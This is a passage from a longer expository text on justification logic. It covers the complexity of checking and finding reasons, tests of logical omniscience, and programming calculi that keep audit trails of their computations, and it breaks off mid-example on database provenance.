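Let d be a constant for the axiom (A∧B)→A and d′ a constant for (A∧B)→B. The sum d+d′ supports both axioms, so if x is a reason for A∧B, then (d+d′)·x is a reason for both A and B. To find out how the term supports B, a checker has to try both sides of the sum. A term with twenty sums allows over a million combinations of sides.

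### A calculus for reasons alone

The reflected fragment of a justification logic is the set of all its provable justification assertions t:F. Nikolai Krupski, a different logician from the Vladimir Krupski who devised the referential logic of proofs, found a small set of rules that produces exactly this set for LP. Logicians call it the star-calculus:

| Rule | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | nothing | c:A, for each entry in the constant specification |
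| Application | s:(F→G) and t:F | [s·t]:G |
| Sum | s:F, or t:F | [s+t]:F |
| Proof checker | t:F | !t:(t:F) |

J4 uses the same rules. J and JT replace the last rule with extra entries for constants. Factivity has no rule because it appears in a reason only as an axiom that some constant justifies.

Every line of a star-derivation is an assertion, whereas ordinary derivations in LP can contain formulas of any kind. Each rule except the first also makes the term longer. One can therefore work backwards from a term to the steps that could have produced it. If the term's outermost operation is application, the last step used the application rule, and the term's two parts are the terms that step combined. If it is a plus sign, there are two possibilities, since the assertion may have come from either side. A constant leaves several possibilities if it justifies several axiom schemes.

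Krupski's procedure for checking t:F follows from this:

1. For each sum, guess which side the derivation used, and discard the other side.
2. For each remaining constant, guess which of its axiom schemes the derivation used.
3. Work from the constants up to the whole term, using unification at each dot to find the formulas that the term omits.
4. Check that F fits the resulting pattern.

Steps 3 and 4 take polynomial time if the program stores each repeated formula only once, and there are at most as many guesses as symbols in t. A list of correct guesses is therefore a short certificate for a "yes" answer, so the problem is in NP. The procedure requires a schematic constant specification that a computer can consult in polynomial time.

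The procedure also works when some reasons come from premises. *Complexity Jumps In Multiagent Justification Logic Under Interacting Justifications* (Achilleos 2014) gives a version in which one also guesses, for each variable, which of its premises the derivation used. The clinic's temperature log showed both a warm freezer and an open door, so one had to make such a guess for it.

### Two cameras in a museum

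Membership in NP doesn't rule out a method that avoids the guessing. But Buss and Kuznets show that any fast method could be used to solve Vertex Cover quickly. Vertex Cover is the classic NP-complete problem of deciding whether a given network has a set of at most L points that touches every line.

Suppose that four corridors run around a museum's courtyard and meet at corners 1, 2, 3 and 4. A camera in a corner watches both corridors that meet there. Two cameras are enough if they stand in opposite corners. Write p₁ for "corner 1 has a camera", and so on. The following formulas then describe the museum:

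V = (p₁∧p₂)∧(p₃∧p₄)

E = [(p₁∨p₂)∧(p₂∨p₃)]∧[(p₃∨p₄)∧(p₁∨p₄)]

V means that every corner has a camera, and E means that every corridor has a camera at one or both ends. V→E is a theorem for any building, however many cameras it needs, so its truth doesn't show whether two cameras are enough. Buss and Kuznets therefore build a term T that can support V→E only through an intermediate step with two cameras, such as V→(p₁∧p₃) followed by (p₁∧p₃)→E.

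The shorter version of the proof, by Buss and Kuznets, in *The NP-Completeness of Reflected Fragments of Justification Logics*, gives exact sizes for the terms. Its main tool is the chaining of implications from the clinic example. If t supports A→B and s supports B→C, write chain(t,s) for (c₂·(c₁·s))·t, which supports A→C. Start with t₀ = (c₂·c₁)·c₁, which supports X→X, and chain it with sums:

t₁ = chain(d+d′, t₀)

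t₂ = chain(d+d′, t₁)

The term t₁ supports both X∧Y→X and X∧Y→Y. The term t₂ applies the same step twice, so it supports V→p₁, V→p₂, V→p₃ and V→p₄. In general, tₖ has 8k+5 symbols and supports the implication from a conjunction of 2ᵏ members to any one of them. For example, t₁₀ has only 85 symbols but works for any of 1,024 members.

This works because V is balanced, with each letter two steps away. In the unbalanced formula ((p₁∧p₂)∧p₃)∧p₄, reaching p₁ takes three steps and reaching p₄ takes one, so the length of the term would partly reveal the choice.

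The next term selects two corners. Let q be chain(t₂, t₀), which supports the same four implications as t₂, and let c∧ justify X→(Y→X∧Y) as before. Then:

- q supports V→pᵢ, for any corner i.
- chain(q, c∧) supports V→(Y→pᵢ∧Y).
- c₂·chain(q, c∧) supports (V→Y)→(V→pᵢ∧Y).
- (c₂·chain(q, c∧))·q supports V→pᵢ∧pⱼ, for any corners i and j.

Call the last term P. It has 71 symbols, and it shows that someone chose two corners without showing which.

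The second half of the detour goes from the two cameras to the corridors. The constants a and b stand for the two axioms about "or". The term chain(t₁, a+b) leads from the two cameras to one of them, and from there to the conclusion that a corridor next to it has a camera. Four copies of this term, joined with c∧, form a term R of 151 symbols. R supports (pᵢ∧pⱼ)→E exactly when cameras in corners i and j watch every corridor. The finished term, T = chain(P, R), has 227 symbols.

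T has twelve plus signs, four in P and eight in R, so there are 4,096 ways to choose a side at each one. Four of these ways yield V→E. Two put the cameras in corners 1 and 3, once in each order, and the other two put them in corners 2 and 4. So T is a reason for V→E, and finding any of these four ways also shows where to put the cameras.

For a single camera, the construction gives a term with 155 symbols and six plus signs. None of the 64 ways to choose one side of each plus sign yields V→E, because no corner touches all four corridors. The term is therefore not a reason for V→E, though V→E is a theorem and has other reasons.

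The construction works for any network in which the number of points, the number of lines and the size of the cover are all powers of two. Other networks need padding first. Adding a separate pair of joined points raises the required cover size by one, adding a star-shaped piece supplies extra lines, and adding isolated points supplies any points still missing. The padding enlarges the network by only a constant factor.

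The terms also stay short. For 64 corners, 128 corridors and 32 cameras, the term has 11,507 symbols and 960 plus signs. A computer can write it down immediately, but trying every combination of sides of the plus signs would take 2⁹⁶⁰ attempts. A method that checked all such terms quickly would also solve Vertex Cover quickly, and therefore every problem in NP.

The proof also has to rule out cases where T supports V→E by a route unrelated to cameras. Buss and Kuznets therefore assume that the constant specification is axiomatically appropriate and schematically injective. Under these conditions, checking is NP-complete for J, JT, J4 and LP, and for several logics that combine terms with boxes.

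### Writing the choices down

Buss and Kuznets report that checking takes polynomial time when the logic has no sum and each constant justifies at most one axiom scheme. Under these conditions, nothing in a term can stand for two different steps, so Krupski's procedure requires no guessing.

Removing the plus sign alone isn't enough to make checking easier. Suppose that one constant justifies both (A∧B)→A and (A∧B)→B, and another justifies both axioms about "or", like the constant in Kuznets's sum-free realization. These constants can replace d+d′ and a+b in the museum's term. The term then has no sums but is as hard to check as before.

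This suggests that a format for reasons should record every choice when it is made. In T, one can replace each sum with the side that the derivation used. The new term is a fuller record, yet it has 203 symbols instead of 227 because it omits the unused alternatives. A program can check it with one unification for each of its 101 dots.

Writing down the right intermediate formula also helps. If the reason comes with the formula p₁∧p₃, which states where the cameras are, a checker can deal with each camera and each corridor separately. There are four ways to reach each of the two cameras from V, and four ways to get from the cameras to each of the four corridors, so the checker has 24 possibilities to try instead of 4,096. The choices were hard to reconstruct because all four corridors had to share the same two cameras, which the term didn't mention.

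Recording a choice takes little work for whoever writes a reason, since they have already made the choice, but the rule doesn't help someone who still has to place the cameras.

Some sums, such as the reason a·x+b·y for A∨B, involve no choice to record. While nobody knows whether x supports A or y supports B, discarding one side could discard the only one that works.

### Does any reason exist?

Someone with a formula F but no term may want to know whether F has a reason. If the constant specification is axiomatically appropriate, F has a reason exactly when F is a theorem. Every theorem has a reason by internalization. The converse is immediate in JT and LP, where t:F implies F, and Buss and Kuznets note that it also holds in J and J4. Finding out whether F has a reason is therefore as hard as finding out whether F is a theorem.

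This is harder than checking a single assertion, because F can contain several assertions joined by "or", "not" and "if … then". Kuznets's algorithm tries to make F false. Kokkinis describes its two parts, saturation and completion. Saturation takes the formula apart, and at each "or" it guesses which part is true. It ends with two lists, the assertions that must hold and those that must not. Completion then checks that the star-calculus can't derive anything on the second list from the first.

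Take the formula (x:A∨y:B)→[a·x+b·y]:(A∨B). To make it false, x:A or y:B must hold while [a·x+b·y]:(A∨B) fails.

| Guess | The star-calculus derives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x:A holds | [a·x]:(A∨B), then [a·x+b·y]:(A∨B) | the attempt fails |
| y:B holds | [b·y]:(A∨B), then [a·x+b·y]:(A∨B) | the attempt fails |

Every attempt fails, so the formula is a theorem. In general, F is a theorem if, for every attempt to make it false, some star-derivation defeats that attempt.

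Problems of this form make up the class Π₂ᵖ. The answer is "yes" when for every u there is a v such that (u,v) passes a test. Both u and v have polynomial length, and the test takes polynomial time. NP problems have only the "there is" part. Σ₂ᵖ has the quantifiers in the opposite order, "there is a u such that for every v", and includes the problem of deciding whether some model makes a formula true. If P equaled NP, both classes would also equal P.

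The museum example can illustrate the extra quantifier. Suppose a fire inspector first chooses which corner in each of several pairs gets a camera, and the museum then places the remaining cameras. The problem is to decide whether the museum can watch every corridor whatever the inspector chooses. Buss and Kuznets prove that a problem of this kind is Π₂ᵖ-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in Π₂ᵖ, and then translate it into justification logic.

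For each of the inspector's pairs, the formula has a premise x:p∨x:p′, where p and p′ stand for cameras in the two corners and x is the same variable in every premise. Wherever the museum's term selects a camera, the new version replaces t₂, or tₖ for a larger building, with the sum tₖ+c₁·x. If the inspector picks p, then x:p holds and c₁·x supports Y→p for every Y, so the term can select the inspector's camera. V now lists only the corners outside the inspector's pairs, so the museum cannot add a camera in a corner that the inspector rejected. The whole formula is a theorem exactly when the museum can respond to every decision the inspector makes.

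Recognizing the theorems of J, JT, J4 or LP is therefore Π₂ᵖ-complete, provided the constant specification is axiomatically appropriate, schematically injective and decidable in polynomial time. Robert Milnikel proved the lower bound for LP in 2007 under the same conditions. For J4, he needed only an axiomatically appropriate and schematic specification, so a constant could justify several schemes.

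Achilleos later showed that the other logics don't need the one-scheme condition either. Milnikel's argument for J4 uses assumptions like x:p∧y:¬p, where a later step picks x or y. In LP, this assumption implies the contradiction p∧¬p by factivity. Achilleos avoids this by adding two new letters for each formula, one meaning that it is true and one meaning that it is false, and premises describing how the letters behave. LP formally allows both letters to be true at once, so the assumption is consistent. The result covers the version of LP in which every constant justifies every axiom, a case that Buss and Kuznets had left open. The method doesn't extend to the reflected fragment, so it doesn't show that checking a given t:F is NP-hard in that version.

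For K, T, K4 and S4, the same question is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Stating such a problem can require alternating between "for every" and "there is" a number of times that grows with the length of the input, whereas Π₂ᵖ allows only one alternation. Theorems with explicit reasons are therefore easier to recognize than theorems with boxes, unless Π₂ᵖ and PSPACE are the same class.

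A formula of justification logic already contains terms, which supply some of the information that a modal prover would have to find. Those terms probably can't always be short. If every theorem of S4 had a realization of polynomial length, one could guess the realization and then check that it is a theorem of LP, which is a Π₂ᵖ problem. This would put S4 in Σ₃ᵖ. Since S4 is PSPACE-complete, PSPACE would then equal Σ₃ᵖ, which most theorists think very unlikely.

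Adding probabilities doesn't make the problem harder. In the logic PJ, which has formulas such as P≥s(t:F), recognizing theorems is still Π₂ᵖ-complete under suitable conditions on the constants. Kokkinis proves that if any model makes a PJ formula true, so does some model with no more worlds than the formula has symbols, counting each part of the form P≥s(…) as two symbols. One can therefore guess the model, including its probabilities, and check it.

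### Several agents and irregular constants

The complexity can rise sharply when several agents use each other's reasons. Write t:₁F for "t is agent 1's reason for F". Achilleos studies two ways in which agents can interact:

- Agent 2 accepts agent 1's reasons: t:₁F→t:₂F.
- Agent 2 can verify agent 1's reasons: t:₁F→!t:₂(t:₁F).

Many combinations of these laws keep the problem at the level of Π₂ᵖ. But for some pairs of agents it is PSPACE-hard, and for some groups of three it is EXP-hard, where EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Under the usual assumptions about constants, satisfiability for every logic in this family is in NEXP, which is like NP except that certificates can be exponentially long.

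Achilleos then found a logic with four agents that reaches this limit. Agent 2 can verify agent 1's reasons, and agent 3 can verify agent 2's. Agent 4 can verify its own reasons, which agent 3 also accepts. A model may need exponentially many worlds, and reasons can pass from one world to another. For many modal logics, a program can examine the worlds a few at a time, but here it has to keep them all in memory to find out what the star-calculus derives. This was the first justification logic known to be harder than its modal counterpart, assuming EXP and NEXP differ.

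Checking a single assertion t:F stays in NP even for these four agents. The worlds matter only for formulas that combine assertions, and t still fixes most of the derivation. Someone who receives a reason from a group of agents can therefore check it much more easily than they can work out everything that follows from the agents' statements about each other.

The constant specification can also change the complexity. If it is empty, as it is for the complete sceptic, the answer to every checking question is "no", and the complexity of recognizing theorems drops to coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a short certificate. Some other specifications make LP undecidable, so no program can recognize its theorems correctly in every case. Buss and Kuznets point out that a few constants are enough for this. LP remains decidable if the specification is schematic and a program can consult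 it.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c > 0. OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026 refuted the hypothesis, and so did Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model found the central algorithm in Anthropic's paper without human input. Lower bounds that relied on the hypothesis have lost their support, although they may still be true, as Lance Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity. The completeness results for justification logic still hold because they do not depend on the hypothesis, and P versus NP is still open.

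The new algorithm won't help anyone check reasons in practice either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best version is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Programs that solve large 3-SAT problems today use a different method, conflict-driven clause learning. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that the new algorithm will never beat it.

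## How does the length of a reason limit what a reasoner can be said to know?

According to standard epistemic logic, anyone who knows the rules of chess also knows whether White has a strategy that never loses. If G follows from F, then F→G is a theorem. Necessitation gives □(F→G), and the distribution axiom gives □F→□G, however long the derivation of G from F is. Logicians call this logical omniscience. *A logic of explicit knowledge* divides it into two problems, that the reasoner knows every tautology (every formula that is true whatever its letters stand for) and that the reasoner knows everything that follows from what they know.

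Nobody has yet found out whether White has such a strategy. In *How to program a never-losing chess engine*, Romano (2026) gives an algorithm that finds one if it exists, but the search may take a long time. In September 2026 Elon Musk was still predicting that chess would be solved "one day". Dornbusch (2026) explains in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »* that solving a game means determining mathematically how it ends if both sides play perfectly.

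Tic-tac-toe differs from chess mainly in size, and its non-losing strategies are easy to remember. Yet some adults lose at it. Artemov and Kuznets point out that Hintikka's framework can explain such a loss only if the loser is not logically omniscient.

### Filters

One remedy is to add a second condition for knowledge. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, by Halpern and Pucella, compares several versions. In the version with awareness functions, each world has a set of formulas the person is aware of. The person knows F if F is true in every world they consider possible and F is in that set. A player who has never thought about a certain line of play can then fail to know that it loses.

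The awareness set can contain any formulas, so someone can know A and A→B but not know B, because B isn't in the set. Halpern and Pucella prove that no law of knowledge holds in the most general awareness models. If the person must also consider the actual world possible, one law holds, namely that whatever someone knows is true.

Restricting the set can restore some rationality, but also omniscience. Suppose that people are aware of every formula built from the letters they understand. Then anyone who understands the letters needed to describe chess again knows every consequence those letters can express. Artemov and Kuznets call the typical result "all or nothing". None of these filters explains why tic-tac-toe is easier than chess.

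Filters are still useful when the reasoner's method doesn't matter. In one of Halpern and Pucella's examples, Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper has decrypted a message, but doesn't care how. An awareness function can represent this without describing the eavesdropper's algorithm, though the person building the model has to explain where the function comes from.

Fitting's condition for t:F has the same form as the awareness condition, with admissible evidence in place of awareness. Unlike awareness, evidence has to respect application, so someone with reasons for A→B and A also has a reason for B, though a longer one.

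### Two tests

Artemov and Kuznets keep the reasoner rational and measure what knowledge costs. Their model reasoner is like a correctly written program that has all the relevant information and lacks only resources such as time and memory. They call a formula that attributes knowledge of F, such as □F or t:F, a knowledge assertion. A logic can then pass one or both of two tests:

- **Weak test:** there is a polynomial P such that whenever the logic proves a knowledge assertion of length n about F, F has a proof of length at most P(n).
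- **Strong test:** there is a polynomial-time algorithm that constructs a proof of F from any provable knowledge assertion about F.

A logic that passes the strong test also passes the weak one, because an algorithm can't write more symbols than its running time allows. A logic that fails is logically omniscient in this sense, because a short formula can attribute knowledge to a reasoner who can't feasibly produce the proof.

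The tests measure the proof against the length of the knowledge assertion, not the length of F. Artemov and Kuznets justify this choice with two theorems. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ+bⁿ=cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Fermat wrote it down around 1637, but the statement alone didn't show anyone that it was true, and Andrew Wiles published the first proof only in 1995. The Four Colour Theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The proof assistant Coq produced a proof term for this theorem. A computer can reconstruct the proof from this term and check it, although a human probably can't.

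Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much longer a reason can be than the claim it supports. In 2026 Anthropic published a complete, computer-checked proof of the theorem, which its model Claude had written in Lean. The proof has 13 million lines. According to Anthropic, humans wrote only the one-line Lean statement of the theorem.

### Why the box is too short

Suppose that a modal logic such as S4 passes the weak test. Every tautology F is a theorem of S4, so □F is a theorem too, and F has a proof whose length is polynomial in the length of □F. Since □F is just one symbol longer than F, every tautology would have a short proof.

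It is very unlikely that all tautologies have short proofs that a computer could check quickly. Recognizing tautologies is coNP-complete, so if they all had such proofs, NP would equal coNP. A choice of truth values that makes a formula false is a short certificate that it is not a tautology, but the obvious way to show that a formula with 100 letters is a tautology is to go through all 2¹⁰⁰ choices. If S4 passed the strong test, P would equal NP.

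Counting only the lines of a derivation, regardless of their length, doesn't help the box pass the test. Artemov and Kuznets show that a computer could then guess the derivation's outline and fill in the formulas by unification, so a logic that passed would again imply that NP equals coNP. Restricting necessitation to axioms doesn't help either, because the theorems stay the same and their proofs only get longer.

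Ho Ngoc Duc tried to use an operator to represent the effort of reasoning. In this logic, someone who knows A→B and A may come to know B after some effort. Artemov and Kuznets show that "F can become known after effort" has the same weakness as □F, because the operator adds only a fixed number of symbols no matter how much effort it takes to learn F.

### Adding information to the assertion

Artemov and Kuznets therefore make knowledge assertions more informative one stage at a time. The theorem A→A, with its five-line proof, shows the stages:

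| Knowledge assertion | What it records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| □(A→A) | no part of the proof | fails both tests, assuming NP ≠ coNP |
| □₅(A→A) | the number of steps | passes the weak test if length means number of lines |
| [(•·•)·•](A→A) | the tree of steps | passes the weak test if length means number of symbols |
| [(c₂·c₁)·c₁]:(A→A) | the tree and the axiom schemes | passes the strong test |

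In the second row, an axiom counts as one step, and applying an m-step result to an n-step result gives a result of m+n+1 steps. The assertion □ₙF counts as n symbols longer than F. If n were written in decimal notation, a million steps would take only seven digits to write, and the assertion would be too short for its proof.

Only the fourth row leaves nothing to guess. Its logic is the part of LP without sum, with a schematically injective constant specification.

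### Which justification logics pass?

Artemov and Kuznets's *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem* gives the exact results for J, JD, JT, J4, JD4 and LP. JD and JD4 add the axiom ¬t:⊥ to J and J4, respectively.

| Knowledge assertion | Constant specification | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| t:F, for any term t | schematic and axiomatically appropriate | weak test |
| t:F, for terms without sum | schematically injective and axiomatically appropriate | strong test |
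| (c:A ∧ d:B ∧ …)→t:F | empty, with the entries needed written into the assertion | strong test |

In the first two rows, a computer must also be able to consult the specification in polynomial time. The specification must be axiomatically appropriate because otherwise some theorems would have no reason, and we could not use the logic to assert that someone knows them.

The last row deals with information hidden in the constants. A constant specification can be infinite, so a short term may rely on a lot of information that the assertion doesn't contain. Artemov and Kuznets write the entries that the reason uses into the assertion, which makes it longer. Sum causes no problem here because the entries are single formulas, not patterns, so a program can keep track of every possibility.

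All three results follow from how hard it is to check an assertion. If checking is in NP, a proof of F can consist of the assertion followed by the correct guesses. If checking takes polynomial time, the assertion can serve as its own proof, because a program can read t:F, verify it and output F. This agrees with the standard definition by Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow, who count any string as a proof if a computer can determine in polynomial time which theorem it proves.

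The 2014 paper goes further and uses ordinary derivations as proofs, with length measured in written symbols. This works only with formulas stored as shared graphs. Otherwise, repeated use of the term e, which doubles a formula each time, can make the derivation exponentially longer than the term, even when the term is a reason for a theorem as short as P→P. P→P has a much shorter proof, but such a term doesn't record it.

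The tests accept any proof of F. In the museum example, finding the cameras from the term T is hard in general, but V→E is easy to prove without them. An algorithm could satisfy the strong test on this assertion by returning the easy proof. So although checking terms with sums can be NP-complete, this alone doesn't show that they fail the strong test. Because any proof is accepted, a logic can also pass the test without giving anyone a way to trace the derivation the reasoner used.

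### What the tests don't measure

The weak test depends on how one measures proof length. Artemov and Kuznets point out that every logic passes if every proof counts as length 1. They recommend counting symbols or bits, the measure relevant to a computer. The strong test is harder to manipulate because it limits running time, so the measure of proof length hardly matters.

A harder problem is that polynomial bounds concern infinitely many formulas of growing length. Chess and tic-tac-toe are single finite games, so neither test can classify them. Artemov and Kuznets instead explain the difference between the two games by the actual lengths of the proofs. An average adult can remember a proof that a tic-tac-toe strategy never loses, especially using the board's symmetries, while such a proof for chess is infeasible "with the current state of technology". This explanation is plausible, but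 it makes the limits of knowledge depend on the available machines. For example, Claude's proof of Fermat's theorem is far too long for a person to check line by line, but Lean has checked it.

The tests also don't make reasons easier to find, because they start from t:F. Someone who has only F still has to find t, and Artemov and Kuznets acknowledge that this may not be feasible. I think the difficulty of knowing something should lie in finding a reason for it, since a person who can state Fermat's theorem but has no reason for it doesn't know it.

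The tests apply to a logic and don't measure how long anyone thinks, and Artemov and Kuznets identify the reasoner with the logic it uses. By internalization, every theorem F has a term t for which t:F is provable, whether or not the reasoner has ever constructed t. They accept this because a rational reasoner should be able to derive whatever its logic proves. They suggest using □F for what someone could come to know and t:F for what that person really knows.

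Even a constructed reason shows little about the work behind it. Claude proved 30,300 theorems in 11 days, and the final proof of Fermat's theorem uses 29,500 of them. The length of that proof doesn't reflect the other 800 theorems or the time Claude's agents lost when they stopped collaborating effectively.

Finally, the theorems cover only knowledge that the logic itself proves. The clinic's argument starts from a temperature log, a leaflet and a set of rules, none of which is a theorem. Artemov and Kuznets leave reasoning from such premises to future work, because it would require extending Cook and Reckhow's theory of proofs to derivations from assumptions.

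## Can a program carry a record of how it reached its result?

When the clinic's longer reason for C, ((c₂·(c₁·z))·y)·x, was run as a program, it became z·(y·x) in two steps, but neither term contains those steps. A list of them would be a log of the run, which is a different kind of record.

A log records what happened and in what order, including work that contributed nothing to the result, such as the nurse's hour at the fuse box. The reason omits that work. Since 2007, a few logicians and computer scientists have used justification logic to design small programming languages whose programs keep both a log and a reason.

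### A label that no longer fits

The Curry–Howard correspondence relates programs to proofs. Justification logic adds a type for "s is a proof of A", which these researchers write [s]A instead of s:A. Here s is the program's code, the expression before anyone runs it.

Running the program can create a mismatch between it and its type. *Curry-de Bruijn-Howard for Justification Logic* (Bonelli, 2012) illustrates this with (λa.a)·v, the function that returns its input unchanged, applied to v. Before the run, the type [(λa.a)·v]A fits. After one step the program is just v, but its type still contains (λa.a)·v, where the typing rule would accept only v. Changing the label in the type to v would restore the match but erase the only record of where v came from.

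Artemov and Bonelli (2007), in *The intensional lambda calculus*, keep the label and add a trail, which is evidence that connects the old code with the new. Their calculus covers LP without sum. They proved that every typed program eventually stops, and that runs which take the steps in different orders can always be continued to a common result.

Trails can distinguish runs that look the same in the ordinary lambda calculus. In the expression I·(I·b), where I is λa.a, one can carry out either the outer call or the inner call first. In the ordinary lambda calculus, both choices give I·b after one step. In the new calculus the results differ, because the outer call leaves a trail attached to the whole expression and the inner call leaves one attached to b. But no program in this first calculus can read a trail.

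### Units that can read their own trails

Bavera and Bonelli (2010), in *Justification Logic and History Based Computation*, made trails readable. Their basic construct is the audited unit, written !q M, where M is the current expression and q is the trail that led to it. The unit's type contains the original code, so one object holds the starting point, the steps and the result. (The exclamation mark comes from LP's proof checker, but here it packages a program with its history.)

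A trail is built from a small set of labels. With the labels spelled out, the ones needed for a simple run are:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| none | no step |
| β | a function received its argument |
| app(q, q′) | q happened in the function, q′ in the argument |
| then(q, q′) | first q, then q′ |

Other labels record steps inside a function's body, the opening of a unit and the reading of a trail.

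Consider the function λx.λy.x, which takes two inputs and returns the first. Applied to 2 and 6, it runs like this:

| Current expression | Trail |
|---|---|
| ((λx.λy.x) 2) 6 | none |
| (λy.2) 6 | then(none, app(β, none)) |
| 2 | then(then(none, app(β, none)), β) |

The first step applies the function to 2. This happens inside the left part of a larger application, so the β appears inside app. The second step applies the remaining function, which does not use its argument, to 6.

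The trail contains neither number. Someone who also has the original code can use the trail to replay the run, but other programs can produce the same trail. One example in *Explicit Auditing* (Ricciotti and Cheney, 2018) is a program that packs 2 and 6 into a pair. Typed versions of the calculus store more, since each β also contains the function and its argument.

A program reads a trail by supplying a value or a function for each label and combining them from the inside out. To count steps, it supplies 0 for "none", 1 for β, and addition for "app" and "then". The trail above gives (0+(1+0))+1 = 2.

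When a program reads its own trail, the trail records that reading as a step. *Strongly Normalizing Audited Computation* (Ricciotti and Cheney, 2017) gives an example in which a program counts its steps, runs a two-step computation, counts again and subtracts. The result is 5 rather than 2, because the first reading adds one step and storing intermediate results adds two.

A trail stays inside its unit until another program opens the unit. Suppose one unit holds 2, computed from 1+1, and another holds 6, computed as the factorial of 3. A third unit can open both and add the numbers. It then holds 8, and its trail includes both earlier trails and the addition.

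*Justification logic and audited computation* (Bavera and Bonelli, 2015) applies this to access control, following a mechanism by Abadi and Fournet. The function eraseFile may delete a file only if every function called so far had permission to do so. Each call to a named function leaves an entry in the trail. Before deleting anything, eraseFile reads the trail and computes which permissions all those functions share. If an untrusted function ran earlier in the unit, they share none, and eraseFile raises an exception. A check of only the functions still running would miss an untrusted function that had already finished.

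Because programs can act on their own history, the order of evaluation can now change the answer. Let "count" be the step-counting inspection, and run

(λx.count) ((λy.y) 6)

If the evaluator evaluates the argument first, two steps precede the count and the result is 2. If it passes the argument unevaluated, the function ignores the argument and the result is 1.

### When every label fits every result

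Bavera and Bonelli treated a trail as a proof that two codes are equal. Equality works in both directions, so their calculus has a rule for reversing a trail. Ricciotti and Cheney found that this rule, together with trail inspection, makes any two codes of the same type equal.

Suppose an inspection returns the code "factorial of 3" when the trail is empty and the code "1+1" when the trail is a single β. The calculus can't determine in advance which trail will be inspected, so its rules equate the inspection with its result on any valid trail. The inspection therefore equals both codes, which makes the codes equal to each other by symmetry and transitivity. A unit that holds 6 could then carry the label "1+1".

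Bavera and Bonelli tried to prevent such problems by allowing a program to use each trail variable at most once, but the rule for joining two equations gets around that limit. The finding does not contradict any of their theorems, but it does defeat the purpose of the labels, because the reason in a unit's type may have nothing to do with how the value was produced.

Ricciotti and Cheney's own calculus drops the reversal rule, so a trail from one code to another now means that running the first can produce the second. The inspection can still turn into "factorial of 3" or into "1+1", but neither turns back into the inspection, so no trail links those two. Ricciotti and Cheney prove that no trail leads from one fully evaluated code to a different one. Programs can also read trails any number of times and copy ordinary data, which the earlier calculus restricted.

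Ricciotti and Cheney proved that every typed program in their calculus stops, whatever the order of evaluation. They checked the proof in Nominal Isabelle, a version of the proof assistant Isabelle for languages with variables. Termination isn't obvious in such a language because an inspection works through the whole trail, the trail grows with every step, and one inspection can contain another. Bavera and Bonelli had proved termination only for programs without units inside units.

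Ricciotti and Cheney prove that every program in their language stops by using a simplified calculus that doesn't record trails. Its units have no history, and an inspection receives an arbitrary trail. Every step of a real program corresponds to a step in the simplified calculus, so if all simplified programs stop, all real ones do too. Because the proof works for any trail, it should extend to languages with more detailed logs. But guaranteed termination rules out the unrestricted loops of ordinary programming languages, and Ricciotti and Cheney leave larger languages to future work.

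### What it costs to keep the log

The obvious way to run such a program is slow. Each step creates a log entry where it happened, and that entry can block the next step. Suppose an evaluator has just produced the function λy.2 and attached a β to it. The expression is now "β, attached to λy.2" applied to 6, and the rule for calling a function doesn't match because the function has a log entry attached. The evaluator has to move the entry outwards, past the application, until it reaches the enclosing unit. A step underneath 100 nested applications needs 100 such moves, and each adds an app to the trail.

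Trails therefore grow rapidly, and the evaluator has to normalize them after every step by moving the new entries into place and tidying the result. According to Ricciotti and Cheney, the slowdown is quadratic in the worst case as the expression grows and its steps happen further from the unit's boundary. Storing the trails adds further overhead.

Tidying also removes information. Suppose a program takes one step in a function and one in its argument. The two possible orders give different trails:

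then(app(β, none), app(none, β))

then(app(none, β), app(β, none))

The tidying rules merge the two apps in each trail and delete "none" wherever it is next to a real step. Both trails become app(β, β), which still contains both steps but no longer shows which came first. In this respect it resembles the doctor's and the nurse's shared reason z·(y·x).

An evaluator could save work by leaving the entries where they are and moving them later, but doing this carelessly produces a false log. Suppose a function uses its argument twice, and q is the trail of that argument, which the program has already evaluated. If the call happens before the evaluator moves q out of the way, the call copies q along with the argument. The final log then lists the call first and q twice afterwards, although q happened once, before the call. Ricciotti and Cheney point out that this log correctly describes another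 possible run, in which the function receives the unevaluated argument and evaluates each copy separately.

Their solution is to fix the order of events immediately but postpone extracting and erasing the trails. At each call, the evaluator records an instruction to extract the trails from the function and the argument, then add β. It continues with versions of both whose trails are marked for erasure.

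This follows an older technique called explicit substitution. When a function of x receives the argument 2, a simple evaluator searches the function's body and replaces every x with 2. An evaluator with explicit substitutions instead attaches the note "x stands for 2" to the body and looks it up when it reaches an x. It can combine several notes, so it doesn't have to search the same expression repeatedly.

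Ricciotti and Cheney build both ideas into an abstract machine, a precise design for an evaluator that specifies each elementary move. The machine keeps one list of expressions to evaluate and another of finished values. Each main computation step takes constant time, except reading a trail, which takes time proportional to the trail's length. These are bounds on single steps, not timings of real programs. If no program ever reads a trail, the machine can discard the postponed instructions without carrying them out, so logging adds little computation. Ricciotti and Cheney also prove that the machine's moves are legitimate steps of the calculus.

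### Which rows produced this answer?

Databases have a more practical version of the same problem. Someone who runs a query may want to know which rows an answer came from. Database researchers call this the answer's provenance. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) compute provenance with ordinary algebra. They assign each row a letter, multiply the letters of rows that are used together, and add the products when an answer can arise in several ways.

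Their example is a table with three rows:

| Name | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | a | b | c |
| r | d | b | e |
| s | f | g | e |

The query looks for pairs of a first entry and a last entry. It accepts a pair in two cases:

1. One row has the first entry, another row (or the same one) has the last entry, and their middle entries match.
2. One row has both entries, and some row, possibly the same one, has the same last entry.

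Take the answer (d, e). In case 1, only row r has d, and only row r has both the middle entry b and the last entry e, so the product is r·r. In case 2, row r has both entries, and the row with the matching last entry can be r or s. This gives r·r and r·s. The annotation is

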